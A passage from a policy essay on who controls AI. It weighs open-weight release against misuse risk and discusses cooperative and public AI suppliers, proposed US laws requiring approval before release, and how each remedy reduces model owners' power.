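Software offers decent evidence for this. Defenders have the source code, can search it before anyone else sees it, and need to repair each flaw only once. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws automatically. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, and they also discovered 18 real ones. Project Glasswing worked on the same principle, but its partners got their model before the public did, so it is not an example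 of giving everyone access at once.

A software fix also has to reach the computers that need it. Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, not all of which had installed the fix. If attackers and defenders both had better AI, a bank with a security team would benefit, but a small hospital might be worse off, at least until someone automated the installation of fixes too.

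Suppliers that control access to their models have stopped some attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude to break into about thirty organisations. It banned the accounts and warned the victims. Closed models can therefore be misused too, but the developer of an open-weight model would have had no accounts to ban.

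Zuckerberg's claim is weakest in biology. Nobody can protect every human body in advance, and the Covid vaccines took most of a year even at record speed. More compute gives a health ministry little advantage over someone who has already released a virus. Equal access to a model that could really help someone make a virus would therefore favour the attacker.

Whether any open-weight model has crossed that line is a separate question. Before publishing two models in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copies still fell short of o3, a closed model the company was already selling, and added little to what other open-weight models could do. This is reassuring about those two models, but not about an open release that matches the most capable models. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien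 and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing biology, though it could still use such information when someone supplied it in the question. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open release than for closed because developers can't control an open model after releasing it. They add that the largest models need so much equipment that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

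Delaying open release could reconcile some of this. If security teams, vaccine researchers and public agencies have a capability for six months before anyone publishes a model with it, they can prepare. But the delay also keeps the public behind the models' owners, so the safest version of open release gives up the equal capability that Zuckerberg's balance of power depends on.

### Supply by members or by the public

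In the early 1930s nearly nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one farm in nine did. Private companies saw little profit in stringing a mile of wire to reach two or three customers. President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935 to lend money for rural lines. Its head at first expected private companies to borrow the money, but they showed little interest, and an industry committee reported that few farms that needed electricity were without it. Farmers instead formed cooperatives, typically paying $5 each to join, and applied for the loans. Congress made the lending programme permanent in 1936.

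| Year | Share of US farms with electricity |
|---|---|
| 1920 | under 2% |
| 1930 | about 10% |
| 1935 | about 11% |
| 1940 | about 30% |
| 1950 | nearly 80% |
| Mid-1950s | over 90% |

The Depression accounts for some of the stall before 1935, and private companies might have resumed building as farm incomes recovered. They did extend lines after 1935, sometimes to take the best customers before a cooperative reached them. Farmers called these "spite lines", and they created the same problem as the entrant that serves only the city. Even so, the cooperatives served areas that companies had declined to serve. Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback studied the loans county by county and found that the loans raised crop output and productivity, and that borrowers eventually repaid nearly all of the money.

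Electing the board gave members a say that no Bell subscriber had, but they haven't used it much. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local ownership, found in 2016 that in most cooperatives fewer than a tenth of members voted in board elections. Low turnout can mean that members are content, but it can also let a small group run a cooperative for decades. The vote is valuable mostly because members can use it if things go badly wrong.

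The members also depended on suppliers they didn't control. Most cooperatives owned poles and wires but bought their power wholesale, often from the private companies that had refused to serve them. Such suppliers could cause serious problems. When some Midwestern towns tried to set up their own electricity systems, for example, the Otter Tail Power Company refused to sell them power or carry it over its lines. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that the refusal was an illegal use of monopoly power. An AI cooperative would be in much the same position. Ten thousand members could rent a server, choose an open-weight model, set their own privacy rules and vote out a bad board, but they would still need somebody else to train the next model.

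Switzerland has shown that public institutions can train a model themselves. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training data and methods, so outsiders can check what went into it, which they can't do with most open-weight models. About 40% of the training data was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models at release, but it may still suit a Swiss ministry that needs a dependable model for its own documents.

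Tan and colleagues want many more such projects. They argue that open-weight models need public money to run them as well as to train them, and that the institutions hosting them should answer to the public. Some of them belong to the Public AI Network, which works to build such services. They admit that Europe has divided its efforts too much. Separate teams used public supercomputers to build models for French, Finnish, Norwegian and other languages, and none had enough compute to come close to the most advanced models. Newer projects such as OpenEuroLLM pool the work. Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and charitable funding, but accepts that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest laboratories.

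Broadband offers another model. Community Networks' *Universal Access* argues that the public should own the network and let private providers compete to offer service over it. The equivalent for AI would be a government that owns data centres and rents them on equal terms to anyone who wants to run an assistant. South Korea's programme, which lends processors to three companies, is a step in that direction, although the government chooses them.

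A public supplier could move power from the companies to the state. Albert Burleson, who ran America's mail and, in 1918, its telephones, used the wartime Espionage Act in 1917 to keep the socialist magazine *The Masses* out of the post, although the Post Office served everyone at a uniform price. A government that ran the only assistant could do far worse, because it would know what people asked and decide what they were told.

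This objection is decisive against a state monopoly but much weaker against a public supplier alongside private ones. In the country with five AI companies, the president who refused to leave office had a 17% chance of silencing every assistant and a 99.8% chance of getting a surveillance system. Adding a government-owned assistant that always obeys would leave the chance of silencing every assistant at 17% and raise the chance of getting a surveillance system only to 100%. If the sixth assistant instead belonged to a cooperative as likely to refuse as the companies are, the chance of silencing every assistant would fall to about 12%. But if a free state assistant drove all the others out of business, that chance would rise to 100%.

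Whether a supplier can crowd out the others and whether anyone can run its model independently matter more than who owns it. The Swiss model Apertus does well on both, since universities made it and anyone may run it. If a future Swiss government tried to censor the official version, people could keep using the earlier one.

### Public authority over release

None of these remedies gives the public a say over a model that a company is still developing. Legislators could provide one by requiring evaluations or approval before release, and in late 2026 several members of Congress were trying to pass such requirements.

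In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
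| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval at release wouldn't cover a model that a company kept for its own use, which is the kind that could concentrate power by giving a few people exclusive access. Evaluators working inside the companies would at least know that it existed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and the leading models could improve several times over in that time.

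Konwinski fears that safety measures will limit access to the most advanced AI to people whom a few companies approve, and licensing could make that worse. The history of airline regulation supports this concern. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could fly the main routes between American states, and it didn't let in a single new major airline. Carriers that flew only within California were outside its control and charged roughly half as much for similar distances. State telephone commissions also turned away Bell's competitors.

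In 1978, Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares but kept the safety rules, and new airlines still entered the market. The board had considered whether the market needed another airline, which let existing airlines argue that it didn't. Safety regulators consider whether an aircraft is fit to fly. An AI law could likewise limit officials to judging safety and forbid them to consider the effect on established developers.

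Cost would still favour large companies. If a review costs $20 million, a developer with 100 million users pays 20 cents per user, while one with a million users pays $20 per user. Legislators can reduce this disadvantage by exempting small developers, as California did in 2025 when it limited the strictest duties in its frontier AI law to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Open-weight models are harder to accommodate because nobody can recall them after release, so a cautious regulator has the most reason to refuse them. Each refusal would leave people more dependent on the companies that sell closed models.

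Incumbents will also try to write the rules. In October 2026 The Next Web reported on a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it too weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. A weak law can suit the largest companies as well as a strict one can, if it replaces state rules they dislike without constraining their best models.

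It also matters who would run the regulator. The president can fire the commerce secretary at any time, and any of these bills would probably need the signature of President Trump, who ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused the Pentagon's terms. An official who can block a model for safety could threaten to block it for other reasons. Published reasons, short deadlines and appeals to independent courts would limit that power, though the Anthropic litigation shows that judges can disagree about how much. An independent commission would be safer than a department because a president couldn't easily dismiss its members, though recent presidents have been challenging that protection.

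### What each addition takes from the owners

The table shows how each of the four additions would affect suppliers' powers over their users if it worked about as well as its supporters could reasonably hope.

| Owner's power | Easier switching | Open weights | Cooperative or public supply | Authority over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best model in-house | Remains | Remains, since owners choose what to publish | Remains, unless public models catch up | Reduced only if officials can inspect unreleased models |
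| Choose who gets a model first | Remains | Remains | Remains | Reduced if the law sets the order |
| Change an assistant for everyone | Users can leave | Gone for people with a copy | Passes to the members or the public body | Reduced if large changes need review |
| Raise prices or cut limits | Reduced, where rivals are comparable | Reduced to the cost of running a model | Reduced for basic assistants | Remains |
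| Cut off a customer | Does less harm | Gone for people with a copy | Reduced if the supplier has a duty to serve | Remains |
| See what people ask | Remains, and the new supplier sees it too | Gone for people who run the model themselves | Passes to the members or the public body | Remains |
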